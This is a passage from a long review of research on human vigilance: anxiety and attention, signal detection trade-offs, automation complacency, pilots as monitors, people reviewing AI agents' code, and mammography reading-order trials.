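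*Hypervigilance strikes a balance between external and internal attention* (Wang, Verschooren and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring performance. The researchers played an unpleasant sound, unrelated to the task, to 49 healthy people who were switching their attention between their surroundings and the contents of their own minds. Skin conductance and the participants' ratings of the sound confirmed that it had put them on edge. Switching in one direction is normally harder than switching in the other, and the sound reduced this difference.

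This greater balance came with a drawback. Wang and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for an answer until it reaches a threshold, which represents caution. The "drift rate" is how fast good evidence comes in. With the sound, the drift rate fell on trials where people had to keep their attention on internal material, possibly because they were less able to ignore their surroundings. A lower drift rate resembles a loss of sensitivity more than a change of criterion. In Parasuraman's experiments, sensitivity fell when people had to compare fast events with a remembered standard. Hypervigilance may therefore do most harm to an engineer who has to remember what a normal graph looks like, though nobody has tested this directly.

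Threat doesn't always make people scan more widely, either. Rösler and Gamer found that people who expected an electric shock they could avoid scanned less, while their hearts slowed and their skin conductance rose. A systematic review of 11 eye-tracking studies of PTSD, with 456 participants, found little support for enhanced threat detection or for hypervigilance, although hypervigilance is one of the disorder's listed symptoms. It did consistently find that people with PTSD keep looking at a threat for longer.

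An instruction to look out for danger may also be too vague to direct attention. In four experiments reported in *Not looking for any trouble* (Brown, Berggren and Forster, 2019), people searched for anything threatening, but this goal did not make threats in general capture their attention. An engineer told to watch for "anything that looks wrong" may have a similar problem, and a list of specific warning signs would probably help more.

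### Faster detection and poorer control in anxious people

Anxious people notice some threats sooner. The textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* describes a 1998 experiment by Bradley and colleagues in which anxious participants responded faster to threatening faces than to neutral ones, and slower to happy faces. In eye-tracking studies, people with generalised anxiety disorder more often looked at threatening pictures first, and their eyes reached those pictures faster.

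A short spell of worry can have a similar effect on people who aren't usually anxious. In one experiment, 56 students who seldom worried spent some of the time worrying and some doing mental arithmetic. While worrying, they responded faster to a probe that followed a threatening word if it appeared where they were already paying attention. When it appeared elsewhere, threatening words slowed them down. For an engineer monitoring twelve dashboards, the slower responses would probably outweigh the faster ones.

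In 2007, Michael Eysenck and his colleagues proposed an explanation called attentional control theory. They argue that anxiety weakens a person's ability to direct attention towards a goal and strengthens the pull of striking events. Many experiments have since linked anxiety with difficulty ignoring distractions, even when nothing threatening is present.

Threats can draw people's attention even when looking at them does harm. In earlier research, looking at a distractor of a certain colour sometimes triggered an immediate shock, yet people looked at it more often than at an equally conspicuous neutral one. Mikhael, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *You Do It to Yourself*, addressed the possibility that people hadn't realised their own glances caused the shocks, and found that the bias persisted even when looking was entirely counterproductive. Dolan (2025), in *Negative images hijack attention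 and linger in memory, new study shows*, reports an experiment with milder material, in which pictures of distressed people or threatening animals disrupted sustained attention more than neutral or pleasant pictures did.

Psychologists say that anxious people who are slow to look away from a threat have "difficulty" disengaging, which implies that the delay is involuntary. In *The role of motivation in delayed disengagement from threat in anxiety*, Musikoyo, Rayment and Watson point out that nobody had rigorously tested this. They ran three preregistered experiments in which people had to leave an emotional picture and respond to a target elsewhere on the screen, and they question whether anxious people are unable to disengage. If anxious people linger because they want to monitor the threat, a manager could do something about it, for instance by having a colleague take over the system they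 are worried about. Some experiments have also found that threat improves people's pursuit of a goal, so attentional control theory can't be the whole explanation.

Early attention to a threat may also turn into avoidance. *Trait anxiety affects attentional bias to emotional stimuli across time* reports that anxious people, free to look anywhere, first turned towards threatening pictures and then, after about seven seconds, avoided them more than calmer people did. Many other studies with long viewing times have found no effect of anxiety. If the pattern is real, an experiment that measures only the first glance will overstate how well anxious people monitor.

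Watchfulness can outlast the danger. In an experiment with 78 people, a cue that had signalled a threat kept attracting and holding their gaze after the threat had stopped, although their pupils and their own ratings showed that most of the fear had gone. *The dynamic features of long-term habituation of negative emotions* reports that arousal generally subsided when people saw negative material repeatedly over seven days, but less so in people with higher trait anxiety, who seemed to stay in a fixed "vigilance–monitoring" mode. An engineer may likewise keep checking a database that once failed, long after its repair, and neglect parts that nobody has looked at.

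Few of these studies used engineers. Most tested students or other volunteers on faces, words and coloured shapes for less than an hour. The results on distraction probably apply to engineers better than those on fast detection, because anything alarming can distract an engineer, but faster detection depends on the fault looking like a threat, and a gradual memory leak doesn't look like one.

### Hurried decisions under stress

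After a warning is noticed, somebody still has to decide what it means. Janis and Mann use "hypervigilance" to mean a hurried search, which they consider a defective way to make decisions because the person seizes on an option before examining the others.

An experiment with 101 students supports their description. The students solved decision problems on a computer under stress they could control, stress they couldn't control, or no stress. Both stressed groups were much more inclined than the unstressed group to answer before considering every alternative, and to go through the alternatives in no particular order. Whether they could control the stress made no difference. The way students scanned the alternatives was related to how often they answered correctly. The problems had no time limit, so the stressed students hurried unnecessarily.

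Johnston, Driskell and Salas challenged the conclusion in 1997. They argued that the hypervigilant strategy is called "defective" by comparison with a full analysis, which many real tasks leave no time for. In their experiment, which used a naturalistic task with time pressure, participants who used the hypervigilant strategy did better than those who used the vigilant one.

The two results can be reconciled by considering how much time is available. With unlimited time, skipping an alternative has no useful benefit and may miss the right answer. Under a deadline, reading everything uses up time needed to respond. Suppose an operator has 60 seconds to respond to an alarm, and ten instruments that take ten seconds each to read. An operator who reads them in order will have read six when the time runs out, and the decisive one may be the eighth. An operator who goes straight to the three that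 usually matter needs 30 seconds and has another 30 to act or look again.

This only works if the operator knows which three matter. In research for the U.S. Army Research Institute, groups of soldiers judged the risk in a series of situations and could stop to reassess as new information came in. In familiar military scenarios, the experienced groups were more likely to stop when the most informative cues appeared. They had no such advantage in medical triage, which was unfamiliar. A quick, selective scan is therefore reasonable for a known kind of failure but risky for one that nobody has seen before.

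Johnston, Driskell and Salas tested a quick decision strategy, which a person can follow calmly. Their result is a good reason not to insist on exhaustive checklists when people have only seconds to decide, but it doesn't support the idea that frightened people decide better. It also concerns decisions made over a short period, so it provides little evidence about hypervigilance as a lasting state.

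### Limits of the inverted U

Many people summarize this subject with an upside-down U-shaped curve, on which performance is best at moderate arousal and worse when arousal is low or high. The curve is usually named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who trained mice with electric shocks in 1908. The advice drawn from it, to keep staff alert but not frightened, seems reasonable.

The inverted-U curve relating arousal to performance can fit almost any result. A researcher can explain an improvement by placing the participants to the left of the peak, or a decline by placing them to the right. To test the idea, an experimenter has to say beforehand where the peak is, or at least use three or more levels of arousal.

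Evidence from people at work is limited. *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986) tested Janis and Mann's model with questionnaires from executives at 263 medium-size manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to. Of four measures of careful decision-making, only the number of alternatives considered had the expected curved relationship with stress, and that relationship was weak. Because the data were executives' accounts of slow business decisions, they are better evidence about Janis and Mann's model than about control rooms.

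In a more encouraging experiment, 70 office workers were passengers in two 20-minute simulated drives, some with moderate vibration and some without. They took tests of decision-making and self-control before, between and after the drives. Everyone improved with practice, and they improved most with both motion and a moderately engaging task. This fits the left half of the curve, where more arousal helps under-stimulated people. The experiment had no highly arousing condition, so it couldn't show whether performance declines on the right half.

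Arousal also takes more than one form. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge state, in which people find a situation demanding but believe they can cope, from a threat state, in which the demands seem to exceed their resources. In the threat state, the heart and blood vessels work less efficiently and people want to withdraw. Two engineers with the same pulse may therefore be in different states, which a single scale of arousal would not distinguish.

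*EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration* describes an attempt to raise vigilance with challenging events instead of frightening ones. People blinked less, moved their eyes faster and further, and showed brain activity associated with less fatigue. The approach is attractive for dull monitoring jobs, but these are signs of alertness, which doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a fault.

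Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, measured pupil size, which reflects the activity of the brain's arousal system, during two visual monitoring tasks. The pupil's brief widening in response to events tracked the decline in performance, but its resting size did not. A manager who tries to raise everybody's general arousal may therefore be adjusting the wrong thing.

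A different theory, by J. A. Easterbrook, could explain the right side of the curve. It holds that people can take in fewer cues at once as their arousal rises. *The neural impacts of gun violence exposure on adult attentional mechanisms*, a pilot study, uses this theory to explain why a warning cue changed brain responses less in people exposed to gun violence than in other people. The theory seems to conflict with the wide scanning that Kimble and colleagues observed. They could both be right if hypervigilant people scan a larger area but take in less each time their eyes stop, but testing this would take an experiment with real targets.

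### When extra false alarms are worth having

A more watchful person might also catch more faults by reporting more readily. When the inspector with 1,000 items relaxes the criterion from 0.40 to 0, they catch about one more fault, and false alarms rise from about 50 to about 106.

Each extra fault detected thus brings about 60 extra false alarms, which are worth accepting if a miss does more than 60 times as much harm as a false alarm. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the extra 56 take a little over nine hours. That time is well spent if the missed fault could destroy an aircraft, but hard to justify if it would misalign a button. A false alarm can also be disastrous, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for a hostile aircraft and shot it down.

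Signal detection theory also gives the best criterion for any pair of costs:

c = ln[(sound items ÷ faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

If there are 99 good items for each faulty one and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, this gives the criterion of 1.85 from the original example. The best criterion is 0.40 when a miss is about 37 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0 when it is 99 times as bad.

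Personal accountability can change how an inspector weighs missed faults against false alarms. An inspector who has to answer for every missed fault, but not for colleagues' wasted hours, has a reason to report too much. If colleagues complain about being woken for nothing, the same inspector has a reason to keep quiet. Neither pressure necessarily makes the inspector better at detecting faults. There is some evidence that high stakes do more than shift the criterion. In one set of experiments, people decided more accurately when the consequences were greater, and were better at telling which of their answers were right. But a decision can have serious consequences without anyone being personally to blame, so these results don't show the effect of blame.

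So far the calculation assumes that somebody else checks the alarms. Suppose instead that the inspector does it, that items keep arriving at a steady rate, and that k items go by unseen during each check. If the inspector makes r reports per item examined, the share of items examined is 1 ÷ (1 + rk). The relaxed criterion roughly doubles r, from 0.0575 to 0.115, and the expected number of faults caught changes as follows:

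| Items that go by during each check | Faults caught at c = 0.40 | Faults caught at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

Once a check takes as long as looking at two or three items, the inspector who flags items more readily catches *fewer* faults and raises more false alarms. That inspector may miss even more faults in practice, because attention doesn't necessarily return as soon as a check ends. Ilgen and colleagues found that their naval teams also performed worse after a critical signal. Over weeks, repeated false alarms may add alert fatigue, which the table doesn't include.

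A team that wants its inspectors to report more readily should therefore have someone else do the checking, or hold new items in a queue until the inspector returns. Either arrangement keeps the result close to the one in the first row.

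## Experiments with people who supervise automated systems

In many plants and cockpits, a machine does the first search for faults and a person stands by in case it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people less able to do this job. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemicals, and her paper argued from examples rather than experiments. Other researchers have since tested several steps in her argument, first in simulated flight and more recently with people who check the work of AI systems.

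### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often think of operators as slow and unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. That leaves operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. The sense of how much to do, and when, fades without practice. An expert who has spent a long time just watching may therefore handle the process like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

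The operator also has to work out what is wrong. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Bainbridge mentions a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would have no chance to learn.

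Operators' decisions depend on the current state of the plant as well as on general knowledge. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. By the time they took over, they had worked out what it would probably do next and how they would respond. A supervisor who steps in after an alarm lacks this knowledge, and must either act on very little information or take time to gather more, when there may not be enough time.

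Operators who only have to watch and call for help also run into problems. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than half an hour if little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

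Bainbridge overstated her claim that people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, since Mackworth found that they could do so for longer when given feedback. The rest of her argument doesn't depend on this claim.

Better automation can therefore make people worse at supervising it, because operators get regular practice when a system fails twice a week but almost none when it fails every five years. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training. As with rare faults in an inspection, people handle each failure less well when failures are rare, which offsets part of the benefit of having fewer of them.

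Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault hides it, sometimes until nobody can correct it. She opposed making the computer fail on purpose to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one study she describes, people made all the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work.

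In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps, such as running commands or editing files, with little direction. They point out that the person supervising an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished and has to approve steps along the way. Their position paper relies on other people's studies for its evidence.

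### How well pilots keep their skills

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied the level of automation, graded the pilots' flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

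Bainbridge was probably too pessimistic about manual skill, at least for people who had learned it thoroughly, but closer to the truth about knowledge and awareness. These matter more for software engineers, because typing the command is rarely the hard part of handling an outage.

A short time away from the controls seems to do little harm. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had young adults do three simulated flight tasks at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching gauges, and balancing the fuel in several tanks. The computer took over one task for ten minutes, then handed it back. People did not perform significantly worse after the handover than before it. But each group had only six people, and the tasks gave them little to keep in mind, so the study is a weak test of Bainbridge's point about current knowledge.

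While the computer ran one task, participants generally did better at the others but didn't supervise the computer very closely. When the experimenters asked afterwards, they reported noticing 50% of its small errors in tracking the target, 40% in monitoring the gauges and 25% in managing the fuel.

### Automation complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. By 1976 NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents had a category for complacency, but nobody had shown in an experiment that complacency made people miss failures. Parasuraman and his colleagues set out to do so.

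In their second experiment, 24 adults did the same three tasks. They controlled the target and the fuel by hand while the computer monitored four gauges. When a pointer drifted out of range, the computer normally turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer failed to detect the drift, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot it and press a key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions.

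For participants with constant automation, the computer detected the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 of 16 for half of them and 9 of 16 for the rest. For participants with variable automation, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. After the fourth block, participants with variable automation detected more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while those with constant automation continued to miss many more. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who published what appears to be the same experiment in 1993, say that the difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

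In the last two blocks, the computer stopped catching malfunctions altogether. The group that was used to constant automation improved but still did worse than the other group, although both had done the task equally well by hand during training. People who had stopped watching the gauges evidently didn't go straight back to watching them properly.

The number of failures doesn't seem to explain the result. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions per block were no better at spotting them than people whose computer missed two. This is surprising given the low-prevalence effect, but each subgroup was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Tiredness doesn't explain the result either, because both groups worked for the same length of time. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether the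 automation was constant or variable. A pointer that stays out of range for ten seconds should outlast a brief lapse of attention, so participants had probably gone longer than that without checking the gauges.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argues that people form a view of a device when they first use it and keep that view as long as it behaves the same way. Even a computer that missed seven of 16 faults could make people less watchful if it kept missing them at that rate.

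"Complacency" may be an unfair word for this. The experimenters told participants to focus on the other two tasks and warned them that the automation was not completely reliable. Someone who rarely looked at the gauges was partly following instructions. To show that people looked too rarely, one would have to work out how often a sensible person would look, given how much each glance interferes with the other tasks. But both groups had the same instructions, and the group that caught more failures did no worse at the other tasks, so the extra checking apparently did not interfere with them.

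Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They reached similar conclusions about automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. This bias leads to errors of omission, when a person misses a fault because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person acts on wrong advice. Neither training nor instructions prevented it, and it affected teams as well as individuals. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention.

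Unreliable alarms cause the opposite problem, because people stop responding to them. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants answered alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. This resembles the matching that Craig found in vigilance experiments, and it is a poor strategy. If a quarter of the alarms are true and a person answers a quarter of them at random, three-quarters of the true alarms go unanswered. The person also makes the right decision only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% if they ignored every alarm.

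False alarms may also do more damage than missed faults. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley reported in 2007 that an alarm system prone to false alarms made people less responsive when it sounded and less willing to rely on it when it was silent. A system prone to misses seemed to affect only their reliance on it when it was silent. If a team makes its automatic checks more sensitive to avoid complacency, people may start to ignore them.

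### Airline pilots as monitors

Modern airlines assign one of the two pilots to monitor. They began doing this after a crew preoccupied with a burned-out light bulb let their airliner descend into the ground in 1972. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, measured how well pilots monitor, using the same simulator sessions as the study of manual skill. The 16 pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours each on average. While monitoring, they had to call out as the aircraft climbed or descended to each assigned altitude. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, about a quarter, and only one pilot made every callout.

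The pilots did about as well on the last callout as on the first, even though each watch lasted about 16 minutes, long enough for much of the decline in laboratory observers' performance to appear. Casner and Schooler attribute this to interruptions from radio calls, equipment and conversation with the other pilot, which seldom left a pilot free to stare at the instruments for more than a few minutes.

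Interruptions also caused pilots to miss callouts. Pilots made 82% of their callouts when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were doing something else at the moment a callout was due. Even so, 20 of the 35 misses occurred when the pilot was only monitoring. If there had been no interruptions and pilots had made 82% of all their callouts, they would still have missed about 25.

Some of the remaining misses may be due to mind-wandering. The experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about, and 36% of their answers were unrelated to the flight. An earlier study with 18 pilots, *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), gave a lower figure. According to Pacific Standard's *Automation Has Encouraged the Pilot’s Wandering Mind*, unrelated thoughts peaked at 25%, when the pilots were not interacting with the automation.

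Casner and Schooler think that pilots choose when to let their minds wander. Near the airport, pilots have to wait for each new instruction from air traffic control, and they often thought about other things while they waited, without missing callouts. Earlier in the descent, one altitude follows directly after another, but their minds still wandered and they missed callouts. The evidence for this is indirect because the experimenters avoided asking about thoughts when a callout was due, since the question might have reminded the pilot to make it. Only the answers given after a callout was due predicted whether the pilot had made it. In the quieter phase, a pilot who had just made a callout may have relaxed.

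Pilots might do better or worse on real flights. An experimenter sat behind them throughout, and Fraser's results suggest that this alone would improve their monitoring. But the other pilot was working for the experimenters and volunteered no help, whereas a real colleague might have spoken up.

UC Santa Barbara (2015) quotes Schooler as saying that long monitoring is draining, and that interruptions relieve the monotony but also cause lapses. An engineering manager faces the same trade-off when giving the person on a dull watch tickets to work on. The tickets may prevent boredom, but the person will probably miss more of what happens while working on them.

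People who supervise automation also show the usual decline in detection when they watch for longer with fewer interruptions. In a driving simulator, people monitored a partially automated car for 40 minutes and reported hazards that the automation might not handle. They detected fewer hazards as time went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also found the task stressful and hard work.

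### Checking an AI agent's code

Code reviewers can take as long as they like, so brief lapses of attention should matter less for them than for pilots. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that people still miss most faults that give no obvious sign.

The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI. One user checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another realised how little they were checking only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several others said they noticed such lapses only afterwards, so the researchers decided to watch people at work.

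Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent fault that passed the automatic checks, and one with a visible fault that failed them and triggered an explanatory comment. The researchers varied the order between participants. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They saw their first-round results before starting the second round.

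The silent faults were the kind that people make in real programs. In a billing task, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a customer who had received a full refund still appeared to owe money. In a scheduling task, it merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for the scheduling fault to 9 in 12 for the billing fault, but average confidence ranged only from 3.8 to 4.5 on a five-point scale. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 faults they failed to fix, or 79%. Seeing their mistakes after the first round did not make them significantly less confident in the second.

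Their ratings of how *thoroughly* they had checked were more useful. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, ten rated their checking as more thorough for the one they fixed. The ratings were little use for comparing people, since a person who generally gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more careful than others. A team lead might therefore learn more by asking a reviewer "did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" than by asking "are you sure it's right?"

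Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. On the successful tasks, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the fault and testing the repair, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped on the other tasks.

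Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got. From their counts, the 43 unresolved faults break down as follows:

| How far the participant got | Faults left unresolved |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did some general checking, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
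| Recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Rerunning the billing example couldn't reveal the fault, however carefully the participant checked the output, because the example didn't run the faulty code. Only a test with a refund, or a close reading of the code, would have exposed it.

The researchers also tested whether a visible failure makes people check later work more carefully. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent faults before a visible failure in the same round (39%) as after it (40%). But the timing seemed to matter. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. (The overall percentages imply one more fixed fault than these counts include, probably among the 24.) Dissanayake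 and colleagues suggest that a failure renews people's attention, but that the effect may fade after a single success.

The numbers don't fit this explanation very well. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, participants should have returned to their earlier rate of 39% and fixed about four of the 11 faults. They fixed only one, so they did much worse than people who hadn't just seen a failure. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 results came from only six people, so chance remains a serious possibility. The finding that would be useful in practice, the rise from 39% to about 50% directly after a failure, is small. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive.

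The experiment probably makes people look better at checking than they are at work. Two-thirds of the agent's functions were faulty, so the low-prevalence effect hardly applied. Some participants also suspected a trap after seeing their first results, which may account for part of the improvement in the second round. But the low stakes probably lowered performance, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because nothing depended on the code. Participants were 19 to 35 years old, with an average age of 25, and most called themselves intermediate programmers. Senior engineers who know their own system might do considerably better.

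Readers also can't calculate sensitivity or criterion from the published results, because Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants wrongly "corrected" good code. People in the second round may have become better at recognising faults, or just more suspicious of everything.

Two other studies from 2026 are consistent with this. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that programmers are poor and overconfident judges of assertions (statements in a program that check whether it is working correctly) written by language models. Fan and colleagues linked repeated checking of AI-written code to mental load and fatigue.

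### Fatigue, misplaced trust or lack of skill

Fatigue explains little of what happened in most of these experiments. The exception is the driving experiment, which showed a clear effect of time on task. The coding participants did better in the second round than in the first, although tired people should have done worse. Their bodily arousal, measured by smartwatch, gradually declined over the session as their results improved. Practice and feedback may have hidden some fatigue, but the result doesn't support the idea that people need to be on edge to catch faults. None of the experiments tested people who had lost sleep or spent weeks on call.

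Misplaced trust fits the gauge experiment best. Participants had shown in training that they could detect the failures, but they stopped looking for them when the automation behaved consistently. The coding experiment is less clear. Participants knew that the checks were incomplete, and in 65 of 71 cases they did more than run them. They did this about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91% of cases), but the quality of their checking improved in the second. They tested a specific risk in 63% of cases, up from 50%, although this increase could be due to chance. They recognised the fault in 54% of cases, up from 31%, and this increase is probably not due to chance.

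Skill helped programmers fix the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill, but the trend is plausible. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people don't seem to become good at checking an agent's work just by using one a lot. Skill alone is not enough, as the airline pilots' missed callouts show.

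*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that how well people detect errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to identify them, and how well the available interventions work. All three mattered in the coding experiment. Participants fixed 26 of the 40 faults (65%) where they tested a specific risk. By a rough calculation, if they had also done so, with equal success, in the 29 cases where they ran only the required checks or checked in a general way, they would have fixed about 19 more faults, bringing the total from 28 to 47 of 71 (66%).

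This estimate is probably optimistic, since the people who thought of a specific test were likely the better programmers. Even if it is correct, a third of the faults would remain. Better training might help people fix some of those, but an automatic test is better suited to a fault like the one in the scheduling task, which 11 out of 12 people failed to fix.

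## Field trials and records of people who search for rare faults

The pilots and programmers in those experiments knew that nobody would be hurt if they missed something. In real work, a missed fault can hurt people, and vigilance may hold up better or worse because of that. Real faults are so rare that a study needs an enormous number of cases to find out. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 publications on the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four earlier studies of it in real work. Two studied radar operators, one baggage screeners and one radiologists reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast).

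### A trial of reading order in breast screening

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Both readers normally work through a batch of women in the same order, so if their vigilance declines as they read, both will be least vigilant for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether the pair would find more cancers if one of them read the batch in reverse order.

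The researchers published this prediction beforehand in the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. They described reading mammograms as highly skilled and pressurised but also repetitive and "frequently intellectually unchallenging", so a decrement seemed likely.

The trial included 46 screening centres, nearly all for a full year, and 360 readers: 186 radiologists, 143 radiographers with advanced training and 31 breast clinicians. Software randomly chose the reading order for each of 37,688 batches, which typically covered about 35 women each. In the control group, both readers went through the batch in the same order, either forwards or backwards, so a reader going backwards couldn't tell which group the batch belonged to.

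| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 24,681 (4.14%) | 24,894 (4.17%) |
| Cases where the readers disagreed | 20,471 (3.43%) | 20,793 (3.48%) |

Chance could easily explain all of these differences. Records from eight centres had led the researchers to hope for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which narrowly excludes an effect of that size. The readers didn't follow the plan for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, and at 30 of the centres the second reader could look up the first one's decision, both of which may have diluted an effect. But the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid the first decision, and among the first and last five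 women in each batch, where a difference in vigilance should have been largest.

Even so, changing the reading order is a weak test for a moderate decline in detection. Suppose that each reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second, and that their misses are independent. If they read in the same order, both miss 1% of the cancers in the first half and 4% in the second, or 2.5% overall. If they read in opposite orders, both miss 10% × 20%, or 2%. Changing the order therefore detects only one more cancer in every 200, which at English cancer rates is roughly one per 20,000 women screened. To detect one more per 2,000 women, the readers' miss rate would have to rise by about 30 percentage points between the two halves.

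Better evidence comes from the results of individual readers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the first reader's decisions by position in the batch and found nearly the same odds of detecting a cancer at the 40th woman as at the first (odds ratio 0.987, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). The share of women whom that reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so readers raised fewer false alarms as they went on. The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it needed confirming, but a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and most of the decline in laboratory observers' performance usually occurs within that time.

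### Two hours of mammograms

Many readers go through several batches without stopping. In their 2024 analysis of the trial's data, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined such batches together, counting 20 minutes without a decision as a break. They followed readers through as many as 200 women, which takes about two hours at the median pace of 36 seconds per woman. They also identified 2,046 cancers found through symptoms in the next three years, in addition to the 8,761 found at screening.

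Recalls fell from 4.66% of women at the start of a session to 3.69% at the 100th woman and 3.24% at the 200th, while the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The readers' criterion became stricter, and their d′ did not clearly change. The pattern was the same whichever end of the batch the reader started from, so healthier women at the end of a session don't explain it. It also held among sessions of the same minimum length, so it didn't arise because fast readers worked longer.

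Taylor-Phillips and colleagues correctly conclude that the readers showed no significant vigilance decrement, but their figures do not rule one out. They estimate that each additional five women multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998. Compounded, the odds fall by about 4% over 100 women and about 8% over 200. The confidence interval for the 200-woman figure runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%.

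The earlier Norwegian study, by Backmann and colleagues, used records of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, and false alarms fell by 19%. The estimated fall in detected cancers is close to that found by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, who see a partial contrast between the Norwegian results and their own. The main difference is that only the Norwegian estimate is statistically significant.

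Signal detection theory predicts that a stricter criterion alone would also produce a fall of this size. English readers recalled 4.7% of healthy women early in the working day and 3.5% once they had read more than 90 cases. If a reader with constant d′ initially catches 80% of cancers, a criterion shift that large lowers the figure to about 76%.

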